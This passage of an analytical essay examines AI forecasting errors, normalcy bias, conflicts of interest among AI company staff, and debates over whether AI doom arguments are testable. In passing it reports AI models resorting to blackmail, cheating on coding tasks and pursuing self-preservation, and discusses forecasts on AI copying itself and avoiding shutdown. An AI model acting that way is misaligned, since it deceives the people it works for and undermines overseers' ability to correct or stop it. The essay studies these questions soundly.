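Todd made forecasts that were too low and blames two mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it produces an underestimate whenever the faster trend continues. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that steady progress can double a low score repeatedly, so that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as 10%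 to 20%. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. We would expect this improvement if the cause was a misunderstanding, whereas a deep-seated inability to imagine change should be harder to correct.

Past rates of change are another reason for caution. Most proposed laws don't pass, most crises don't become wars and most promising technologies take longer than their inventors hope. A forecaster who starts from such rates will do well on most subjects and badly on the rare exceptions. This differs from normalcy bias because the forecaster has counted how often things change, and would give a high probability of change in a field where change was common. If they kept using the old rates after years of faster progress in AI, the accusation of bias would become more plausible.

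LEAP could test some of these explanations by randomly splitting the panel in half, asking both halves the same questions, and showing only one half a chart of recent AI progress. If the chart brings that half's forecasts much closer to the results, many panellists lacked information. If that half still forecasts far too little progress, the explanation must be something else, and normalcy bias is one candidate.

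### Separating bias from ignorance and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers a statistical method for estimating how much of a group's inaccuracy comes from bias, limited information and noise. Its example, which Augenblick and Rabin also use, is forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. A forecaster who has seen the first toss will say 50% if it landed heads and 0% if it landed tails. Because these forecasts are correlated with the outcome, their variation reflects information.

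Now suppose the forecaster wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time. After seeing the first toss, they will say 60% or 0%, which averages 30% instead of 25%, so their forecasts are biased. Finally, suppose the forecaster has seen a different coin by mistake. They will again say 50% or 0%, and the average is correct, but the variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

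For real events, the method imagines adding up every relevant piece of evidence, including evidence that isn't available yet, into a single number, Z. The event happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster has only an impression of that number, F. Then

bias = average of F − average of Z

information = covariance of F and Z

noise = variance of F − covariance of F and Z

The covariance measures how closely the impression follows the truth. The scale makes the variance of Z equal to 1, so the information ranges from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. The forecaster, unaware of any bias or noise, turns the impression into a probability:

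forecast = Φ(F / √(1 − information))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A statistician observes only forecasts and outcomes, and works backwards to the bias, information and noise that would best explain them. A single event can't separate them, because a forecast that was too low could be the result of any of the three. Over many events, bias shows up as errors in one direction, while noise shows up as scatter unrelated to the outcomes.

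Satopää and colleagues applied the method to geopolitical forecasts from a US intelligence agency's tournament. They worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so their results directly test for normalcy bias. Most groups had the opposite bias. Change occurred on about 19% of the questions, but the model's estimates imply that untrained individuals gave it an average probability of about 38% a month before the answer was known. Superforecasters gave change a probability of about 21% on a slightly different set of questions, where it occurred about 20% of the time.

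The people most surprised by AI in the XPT were superforecasters, a group with almost no measurable bias about change in world affairs, at least over a few weeks. One exception was the last ten days before a question closed, when superforecasters gave change too little probability, apparently because they were competing. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some of them were rounding small chances down to zero, which usually earns a slightly better score and occasionally a terrible one. A forecaster who can imagine change may therefore still forecast too close to the status quo in order to win a tournament.

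Noise can also look like normalcy bias, because it pulls the average forecast for a likely event towards 50%. Suppose AI reaches 84% of the milestones on a list, and the forecasters are unbiased but about as noisy as the untrained individuals in the tournament. Under the model, their average forecast will be only about 76%, so they will seem to expect too little of AI.

Group medians are much less vulnerable to this problem. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, and a median should have a similar effect. In the XPT, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which suggests that individual forecasts were very noisy. But when the median LEAP expert expects two solved programming problems and the answer is at least five, noise probably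 doesn't explain the error, which leaves shared bias or missing information.

Nobody appears to have applied the method to people's forecasts about AI. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies it to language models' forecasts to find out why different training rewards make them more accurate. For example, training with the Brier score helped mainly by increasing the information in the forecasts.

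Applying the method to the existing AI forecasts would probably give a misleading answer. The geopolitical comparisons used between 87 and 191 questions, while the XPT had only 38 resolved questions on all subjects. The method also assumes that events are independent, which was roughly true of questions about bond yields, Ebola and the Syrian civil war but is false of several tests run on the same AI models in the same year. If one unexpected advance raised every score, it would produce many errors in the same direction, which would look like bias under this method. A fair analysis would need perhaps 100 questions spread over several years, some about AI's abilities and others about its use, cost and failures.

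### Capability and catastrophe

Even if sceptics underestimate AI's abilities, the low probability they give to catastrophe could be right. The probability of a catastrophe from very powerful AI is the probability that someone builds it, multiplied by the probability that it then causes a catastrophe. Test scores are mostly evidence about the first probability.

The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study gave a median chance of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, compared with 20% in the concerned group. The median sceptic also did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450. If the chance of displacement is the same every year, that date implies about a 12% chance by 2100. If a catastrophe can happen only after displacement, the two estimates together imply about a 1% risk of catastrophe by 2100 given displacement by then. A sceptic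 whom AI's progress convinced that displacement by 2100 was certain should therefore raise the estimate of catastrophe from 0.12% to about 1%. That is a large revision, but the new estimate would still be only about a twentieth of the concerned group's.

This calculation may understate how much the sceptic should revise. If powerful AI arrives early, researchers will have less time to make it safe, so the 1% should rise as well. Some sceptics may also have given a low figure because they expected slow change, with time to notice and fix problems, and early arrival would remove that reason.

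Respondents in Epoch AI's review gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that AI could give meaningful help to people with little training. That error bears more directly on catastrophe than an error about mathematics does. But the rating describes what a model could help someone do, so a sceptic could still be right about how many people would try and whether anyone would stop them.

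In the XPT, participants' accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use that accuracy to judge those estimates. A sceptic who gave Olympiad gold a 2% chance has good reason to expect more from AI in future. To decide whether the same sceptic is wrong about extinction, we also need evidence about how often capable AI systems escape human control and how much harm they do when that happens.

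## The charge that people with a stake in AI say what pays

In Todd's scoring of recent forecasts, the heads of AI companies were almost the only people who overestimated progress. They also gain the most when other people expect a lot from AI, and their critics doubt that this is a coincidence.

But the same motive can also explain the opposite statement. A company head who promises miracle cures may be trying to attract investors, and so may one who warns that AI could kill everyone, because, as Ng puts it in The Batch, such a powerful technology "has to be worth a lot". Ng adds that warnings let a company present itself as a saviour by contrasting its safe AI with its competitors' dangerous AI. Warnings also create customers for anyone who sells help complying with safety rules, and Ng accuses a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed Californian safety law, of this conflict of interest.

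People who warn about AI for a living face the charge as well, since a safety organisation's donors could stop giving if they were no longer afraid. Critics could also make the charge against Ng, who openly favours open-source AI and opposes rules that would burden it.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has heard both versions of the charge. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), the council's president told him that a cynic would call the company's mission "all marketing". A few months later, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025), a podcast host introduced him as someone ready to fire back at people who call him a doomer.

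Amodei answered the cynic with examples of commercial sacrifices. He said that Anthropic had delayed its first model by about six months because it was unsure the model was safe, and had funded years of research into the inner workings of AI that had no commercial value at the time. These choices are better evidence than a statement of good intentions, because a company that cared only about money would be less likely to make them. However, this is Amodei's own account, and a reputation for caution can also be worth money. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) lists "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" among the company's principles, but a dishonest company would promise that too, so the promise has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

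The charge that AI companies seek favourable rules has some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. But a company could want rules that suit it whether or not its leaders believe their own warnings.

### What the charge predicts

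To test the charge, we have to know which forecast pays. This is unclear for the probability of catastrophe, since a high number might impress investors or frighten customers. It is clearer for the speed of progress. Almost anyone who sells AI gains if people expect powerful AI soon, and so does anyone who raises money to prevent a disaster.

The charge predicts that people with a stake in AI will forecast faster progress than equally informed people without one, and that they will tend to overestimate it. Larger stakes should produce larger errors. People who would profit from slow progress, such as the owners of a software company that AI might replace, should err the other way. If they predict progress as fast as the people selling AI do, money is a poor explanation for the forecasts.

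The bias should also shrink when people leave their jobs in AI, sell their shares or have to bet on their forecasts. Bets are particularly useful for detecting insincerity. Someone who announces a date they don't believe has a reason to change it when a wrong answer would lose them money, whereas someone whose interests have shaped their beliefs would bet on the date they announced.

Daniel Kokotajlo's record is a small test of the charge. He gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2027 both before and after he left OpenAI in 2024, which counts a little against the charge in his case. But he went on to lead an organisation that warns about AI, so an accuser could say he had exchanged one stake for another.

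### Share recommendations from banks

Finance researchers have studied a similar problem with much better data. When a company first sells shares to the public, it hires a bank, called the underwriter, to manage the sale. The same bank employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), report that analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as analysts who didn't.

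An underwriter's analysts might therefore praise a bad company. But they have examined the company closely, so they might know more about it than anyone else. If they do know more, the shares they recommend should do better than the shares independent analysts recommend, and if they are biased, their picks should do worse.

Michaely and Womack looked at 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 "buy" recommendations, 112 from the underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms, and compared the shares' returns with those of companies of similar size.

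| Average return compared with similar-sized companies | Recommended by underwriter | Recommended by others |
|---|---|---|
| In the 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| In the three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| A year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The underwriters' recommendations did much worse. They also tended to come after the price had fallen, when the client most needed help. Prices rose less after an underwriter's recommendation, so investors seem to have allowed for the bias a little, but not enough.

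Michaely and Womack checked whether the underwriters just employed worse analysts by comparing each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other banks' clients. At 12 of the 14 banks, the recommendations of other banks' clients did better, so the analysts could evidently pick good shares when their employer wasn't selling them. If each bank had an even chance of doing better on either kind, a split at least that lopsided in this direction would happen about 0.6% of the time.

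Even this doesn't prove that the analysts were saying what paid. They may have sincerely thought their own clients were special. There is also a selection effect. If several banks make honest but imperfect estimates of a company's value, the highest is probably too high, and the company may hire the bank that made it.

Michaely and Womack thought deliberate bias from a conflict of interest was the main cause, but admitted they couldn't rule out selection. They asked 26 finance professionals to choose between the two, and 23 chose the conflict of interest, including ten of the 13 investment bankers. The poll measured only opinions about motives, although the bankers had no obvious reason to incriminate themselves. Later researchers compared how quickly conflicted and independent analysts revised their recommendations. Selection can explain why an analyst starts out too optimistic, but it less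 naturally explains why one reacts slowly to bad news.

*Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) used a broader definition of a stake. It included business a bank hoped to win as well as business it already had, and it also covered other services, such as advice on mergers. Someone testing AI forecasters would need a similarly broad definition, because an academic who hopes to join an AI company has a stake before receiving any money from it.

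*Conflict or Credibility* defends the conflicted analysts, arguing that their praise was a credible way to pass on good inside information that companies couldn't publish without risking lawsuits. Some of the praise may have done that. But if it had been reliable overall, investors who bought on an underwriter's advice shouldn't have been behind a year later.

### Company leaders' forecasts

AI has no measure like a share price against which people can check every forecast within a year, so they mostly judge company leaders on a few famous remarks.

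On 10 March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He was answering a question about jobs, and he said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make design decisions.

Journalists sometimes made the forecast stronger and sometimes weaker when they repeated it. Three days later Fortune (2025) reported it as 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption changed "may" to "will". In January 2026 Fortune (2026) gave the deadline as six to nine months, which was longer than the original. It also reported that the forecast had turned out largely true at Anthropic itself.

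The original deadline was September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the forecast as a miss. That is right if Amodei meant code everywhere, as "the world" suggests. His remark about twelve months can't be graded, because he said only that it "may" happen and gave no probability.

An accuser would point out that Anthropic sells AI that writes code, so the error favoured its business. But Amodei may have assumed that other companies would soon work as his own did, which would be a mistake about how fast AI spreads and doesn't require a financial motive. Fortune considered him largely accurate about when certain abilities would arrive but less reliable about AI's effects, which fits this explanation.

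AI Forecast Ledger also records misses for Sam Altman of OpenAI, who predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk, who predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. Altman's forecast is hard to grade because people can disagree about when a program has joined the workforce, but Musk's much bolder forecast clearly failed.

Of the 11 forecasts on the site in September 2026, five had settled and only one had come true. But the site selects "the loudest public predictions", which creates the same problem as choosing the bank with the highest estimate. Suppose five company heads make honest forecasts with independent random errors and no systematic bias. The boldest forecast, which is the one that makes headlines, will still be too bold by about 1.2 standard deviations on average.

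Todd judges the leaders less harshly. His rule of thumb is that if they said something would happen in six months, you would have done well to expect it in six to 18. Todd proposed the rule after the 18 months it describes, so it hasn't yet been used to predict anything. The range is also wide. If something forecast for six months away takes 12, the forecast is only half a year out, but progress was half as fast as promised.

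This matters more for longer forecasts. At the same event, Amodei said that in two, three or maybe four years AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields. If leaders are typically up to a year late, we should expect this in two to five years. If things typically take up to three times as long as leaders say, we should expect it in two to 12 years. Both corrections fit Todd's rule for six-month forecasts equally well.

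Todd's scoring is informal. It appears in a blog post that mixes numerical forecasts from the LEAP panel with looser statements, and Todd chose what to include and judged how it had turned out. Todd wrote one of the sources being scored, a March 2025 article, and counts "about three" of its figures as on track and "three or four" as too slow. Todd also has a stake in the result, because critics of that article had accused Todd of believing AI company hype, and a finding that almost everyone was too cautious is a good answer to them.

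The post includes a good example of someone with a stake being right. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to foresee AI's rapid progress in mathematics. When he predicted it in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Anyone who ignored Schmidt because of his investments would have made a worse forecast.

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted the direction coding took. A two-year allowance would excuse almost any error in a forecast of three to six months.

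Amodei's forecast about Nobel-level AI will be a better test because he gave it a probability, "maybe 70 or 80 percent". Suppose we take this as 75% by March 2029, and a critic gives 25%. If such AI arrives by then, the result will favour Amodei's view by a likelihood ratio of 3, and if it doesn't, the critic's by the same ratio. That is useful but far from decisive, so judging company leaders fairly requires many such forecasts, collected before anyone knows the results.

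### Anthropic's staff and the public

Surveys avoid selecting for the loudest remarks. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared what Anthropic's staff and American adults expected of AI. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers expected this of their own jobs.

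*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, describes the methods of two surveys from August 2026. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its own staff from every department and did not weight their answers.

Members of the public could answer "don't know", while the staff could only skip a question. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public chose "don't know", and Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers. This can't explain the gap, because even if 21% of the public had been unsure about the Nobel-level discovery and all of them would have said yes if pressed, the public's figure would be about 52%.

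The staff had plenty to gain from high expectations. On 10 November, Anthropic launched the roadshow to present its share offering to investors, according to its *Announcements*. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's value at $1 trillion later that month. If high expectations for AI raised that value by only 1%, shareholders would gain $10 billion.

Still, one answer among 1,334 would hardly affect the share price, so conscious salesmanship explains the survey answers less convincingly than it explains a chief executive's speech. Park also reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI can already do. Staff who wanted to advertise their product could have exaggerated its present abilities too. But an accuser might reply that people exaggerate most where nobody can check, and claims about 2030 are harder to check than claims about today.

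The staff may simply know more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools. Someone who watches this every day has good reason to expect a lot from AI by 2030, but may also forget how unusual their workplace is.

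Or the staff may have expected rapid progress before they joined, since people who think powerful AI is close are more likely to choose to work on it.

Financial interest, inside knowledge and self-selection all predict that Anthropic's staff will be more optimistic than the public. The gap is therefore good evidence for at least one of these explanations, but it does little to show which, because all three predict it about equally well. A larger gap wouldn't help. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what the staff thought before they joined, what they think after they leave, and how accurate their forecasts are.

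| Cause of the gap | Forecasts before joining | Forecasts some years after leaving and selling shares | Accuracy on resolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Like those of similar people elsewhere | Like those of similar people elsewhere | Too optimistic |
| Inside knowledge | Like those of similar people elsewhere | Like those of similar people elsewhere, as the knowledge goes out of date | Better than outsiders' |
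| Self-selection | Already more optimistic | Still more optimistic | Depends on whether the optimists are right |

### Fairer comparisons

The American public is a poor comparison group because it differs from Anthropic's staff in many ways. A better one would be software engineers at ordinary companies who use AI agents every day and own no AI shares. If one American in a hundred fits that description, the 10,980 adults would include about 110 of them. A survey the size of Anthropic's in late 2025, which reached 51,993 Americans, would include about 520. These engineers would still know nothing about unreleased models, so the comparison would control for general familiarity with AI but not for inside knowledge.

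The LEAP panel includes both insiders and outsiders, but only 20 of its early members worked for the leading AI companies or Nvidia. Comparing them with the panel's 76 computer scientists would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and working for an AI company would need to have a very large effect to produce a difference of that size.

A researcher could also copy the comparison of each bank with itself. Staff at Anthropic and Google would forecast the scores of both companies' next models on the same tests. Suppose their average errors, in percentage points, are as follows, with a plus sign for forecasts that were too high.

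| Forecasters | Anthropic's next model | Google's next model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff | +8 | +3 |
| Google staff | +2 | +7 |

Everyone is too optimistic here, which might be due to a disappointing year. But Anthropic's staff overrate Anthropic's model by six points more than Google's staff do, and Google's staff overrate Google's by four points more than Anthropic's staff do, so the average lean towards one's own employer is five points. Inside knowledge can't easily explain this pattern, because it should bring people's errors about their own company closer to zero. Self-selection still could, because people may join whichever company they think has the best prospects. The design also wouldn't detect exaggeration that benefits the whole industry.

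Bonuses for accuracy could help to separate sincere forecasts from sales talk. An AI company could ask all its staff for private forecasts about the next 12 months, and promise a randomly chosen half of them a substantial bonus for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. If the promise of a bonus makes people forecast slower progress, some of the usual optimism is insincere. If it makes no difference, the staff probably believe their forecasts, though their interests may have helped to persuade them.

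People who change jobs may be the most informative. Researchers could ask new recruits for forecasts before their first day and repeat the same kinds of questions every year, including after they leave. The researchers would have to compare leavers with colleagues who stayed, since news about AI affects everyone's forecasts, and ask why the leavers left. An employee who resigns because AI no longer seems promising will forecast slower progress afterwards, but in that case the change of mind led the employee to give up the stake.

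## The charge that the other side will never change its mind

People with no money at stake can still refuse to listen. Sceptics and people who expect AI to kill everyone accuse each other of this. If the charge is true, the other side's forecast won't change when evidence arrives that should change it. An accuser therefore has to show that the evidence should have changed the forecast.

### Whether arguments for doom can be tested

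Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will develop alien preferences and, once it is powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. (The three critics founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open their essay by noting that their own critics say their work will destroy the world.)

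Barnett and colleagues want predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, not evidence from superintelligence itself, which doesn't exist yet. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable models to behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with both all along. Barnett and colleagues compare AI to a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

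Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and that all of it, including the imitation of Hitler, is human rather than alien.

This reply is hard to reconcile with the title of their essay. If the behaviour of today's models fits human drives better than alien ones, then the theory makes predictions about today's models, and those predictions are doing badly. Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory would most naturally predict us catching AIs plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever do. Neither observation could count against a theory that predicted nothing. A fairer complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't said how much friendly behaviour would count against their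 theory.

They consider friendly behaviour weak evidence because developers train models to be friendly. That is reasonable, but by conservation of expected evidence, if blackmail supports their theory, the absence of blackmail must count against the theory. Suppose they think a leading model has a 60% chance of attempting blackmail in some test if their theory is right, and a 30% chance if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 2 if the model attempts blackmail, and 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, if it doesn't.

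Readers of the essay raised other objections. One argued that some dangers won't appear until models are very capable. If a model isn't clever enough to deceive its trainers, its honesty is weak evidence that a cleverer model will be honest. Another pointed out that a selfish human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster, so human-like misbehaviour in models would be a bad sign even if their preferences weren't alien.

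The first objection explains why there might be little evidence so far, but people who are worried should say how capable a model has to be before they expect the signs to appear. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period when AIs can resist control in only some circumstances and developers can find and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think that what works on weak AI may fail on the first AI strong enough to kill us. Both sides could say now what they would conclude if models that can sometimes resist control accepted shutdown for several years, and what they would conclude if those models didn't.

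### Whether sceptics move the goalposts

The reader who defended Yudkowsky and Soares also complained that sceptics ask for evidence, then dismiss demonstrations of dangerous behaviour because researchers induced it in a toy environment. This complaint is as serious as the one about doom. An experiment realistic enough to satisfy everyone might be too dangerous to run, so a sceptic who rejects every artificial experiment may be asking for evidence that nobody can safely provide.

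To show that someone has changed their standard of evidence, you need a record of what it was. If one sceptic asks for a laboratory demonstration and another dismisses it, neither has changed their standard. Rosenberg and colleagues have one of the few written records. In 2023 they asked concerned participants and sceptics how likely it was that, by 2030, there would be four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing things like self-preservation or resources as a means to other goals. The median concerned participant said 65% and the median sceptic 14%. For the median person in each group, the answer would not have changed their forecast of catastrophe. One sceptic had already reviewed a paper claiming such a result, and thought it just meant that people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own. A concerned participant thought such behaviour was too easy to demonstrate to mean much.

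If these sceptics now find such papers unconvincing, they may be wrong about what the papers show, but they are applying the standard they set earlier.

### How far people should move

An event that both sides expected shouldn't change either side's mind. If a worried forecaster and a calm one both thought AI would pass a certain test this year, they will disagree as much after it passes as they did before.

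The test is whether people change their forecasts as much as they said they would. Suppose three people each give an AI catastrophe a 40% chance. They all think an experiment has a 50% chance of finding dangerous behaviour, and they say in advance how much each result would change their forecasts.

| Forecaster | If the experiment finds it | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 30% | 40% |
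| Second | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Third | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The first forecaster is consistent. The second is not, because a forecaster whose estimate might rise but can't fall should already be at 45%. The third never changes their estimate but is also consistent, because they think the experiment has no bearing on the question. They could be wrong about the experiment, and you could argue with them about that.

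How far a forecaster should move also depends on how likely they thought the finding was. If the first forecaster gave it only a 10% chance, they could plan to move to 58% if it happened and 38% if it didn't, and still be consistent. Nine times out of ten they would move only two points, and their critics would call them stubborn.

The LEAP panel has made some forecasts of this kind. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert said 10% if AI progress was rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it was slow. If progress is rapid and the same experts say 2% in 2030, they will have failed the test.

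### Paying people to persuade each other

In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get superforecasters and experts to converge by having them argue in mixed teams before their final forecasts. It offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts accurately. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The median AI expert's final forecast was a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%.

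Some participants had explanations that don't involve closed minds. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten their own reasoning. They had a dozen teammates, mostly with anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads could change anyone's mind on such complicated subjects. Peter McCluskey, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people still thought recent AI was hype, and he wasn't prepared to argue with them. But one participant suspected that strong team identities had led to "tribal stubbornness".

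XPT participants weren't asked beforehand what would change their minds, so nobody can compare how much their views changed with how much they should have. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough.

### Roots of Disagreement

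The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance, and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers or general researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

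Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on the case for concern and questioned experts in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might settle the disagreement.

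At the start, the median sceptic gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 0.10% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The sceptics' average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so by that measure they moved away from the other side. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. They would have learned this from the news without the project.

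Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the two sides understood each other, because each could list the other's main arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics summarised the concerned group's case, they left out its first argument, which was that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

Another reader thought the concerned group should have moved further. The reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, so if one fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, its supporters should treat that as a strong warning. The reader also thought the concerned group had more to lose by changing their minds, since if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. The point about incentives is fair, but the forecasting records are weaker evidence here, because the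 superforecasters earned them on questions about the next two years or less and later underestimated AI.

### What would move each side

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions, and the organisers turned the best into 37 forecasting questions, some of them near-duplicates. All but one resolve by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no. The table shows the median answers for some of the questions.

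| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
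| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 10% | 20% / 24% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the two forecasts of catastrophe don't have to average out to the group's overall forecast.)

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took such a change as a sign of new evidence and weren't planning to follow the crowd. But the median sceptic wouldn't have changed their forecast at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. That would be sensible if the sceptics already thought those researchers reasoned badly, though an accuser could call it tribal.

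The question about METR narrowed the expected gap between the two sides the most, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, who gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who gave it 22.9%. If the answer is yes, they would be about 30 points apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If it is no, they would be about 19 points apart. Their combined forecasts give a yes about a 22% chance, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30 + 0.78 × 19, or between 21 and 22 points, down from 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at about 5%, and most of it would come from Yael becoming less worried if METR finds nothing.

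Several answers together might narrow the gap more, but participants didn't forecast combinations. The result still weakens the charge of stubbornness, because participants disagree mostly about what will happen after 2030 and so can remain far apart for years without ignoring evidence.

People's statements about how they would react were also unreliable. One question asked concerned participants to forecast catastrophe if two AI disasters occurred, the second larger than the first. Their median forecast was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, and 17% when they spent about an hour on a version of it. The disasters would have raised their forecast in the first case and lowered it in the second. Many concerned participants also said that particular new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but some then lowered them substantially because policymakers were paying attention,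 one from 60% to 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this inconsistent. If it is, these participants changed their forecasts too much, and towards less worry, which is the opposite of what critics of the worried would expect.

### The question that AI has answered

Most of these questions are still open, but the mathematics question about the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems has an answer, because OpenAI's agents solved one of the problems in September 2026.

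The sceptics had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group had. They had also said that it would barely affect their forecasts of catastrophe, while the concerned group had said it would make them slightly less worried. A critic who complains that even a Millennium Prize Problem didn't make the sceptics fear AI would be faulting them for a reaction they predicted in 2023. The sceptics could still have reason to expect powerful AI sooner, since the question only asked whether this would happen by 2030, and it happened years before then.

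The evidence from Paul Christiano, one of the five alignment researchers in the question, doesn't point to a yes. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano gives a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. That isn't quite the probability in the question, but he could only have reached 50% by halving his estimate if he had started at 100%.

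People may still argue about the METR question after it resolves. A LessWrong reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked what counted as avoiding shutdown. An AI might only have to start a new copy of itself when someone turns one off, or it might have to break into secure computing clusters, which is far harder. One sceptic had already said that AI might have these abilities "only barely", and that this wouldn't worry him much. If METR reports a borderline case, each side could choose the interpretation it prefers.

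### METR's report on Anthropic

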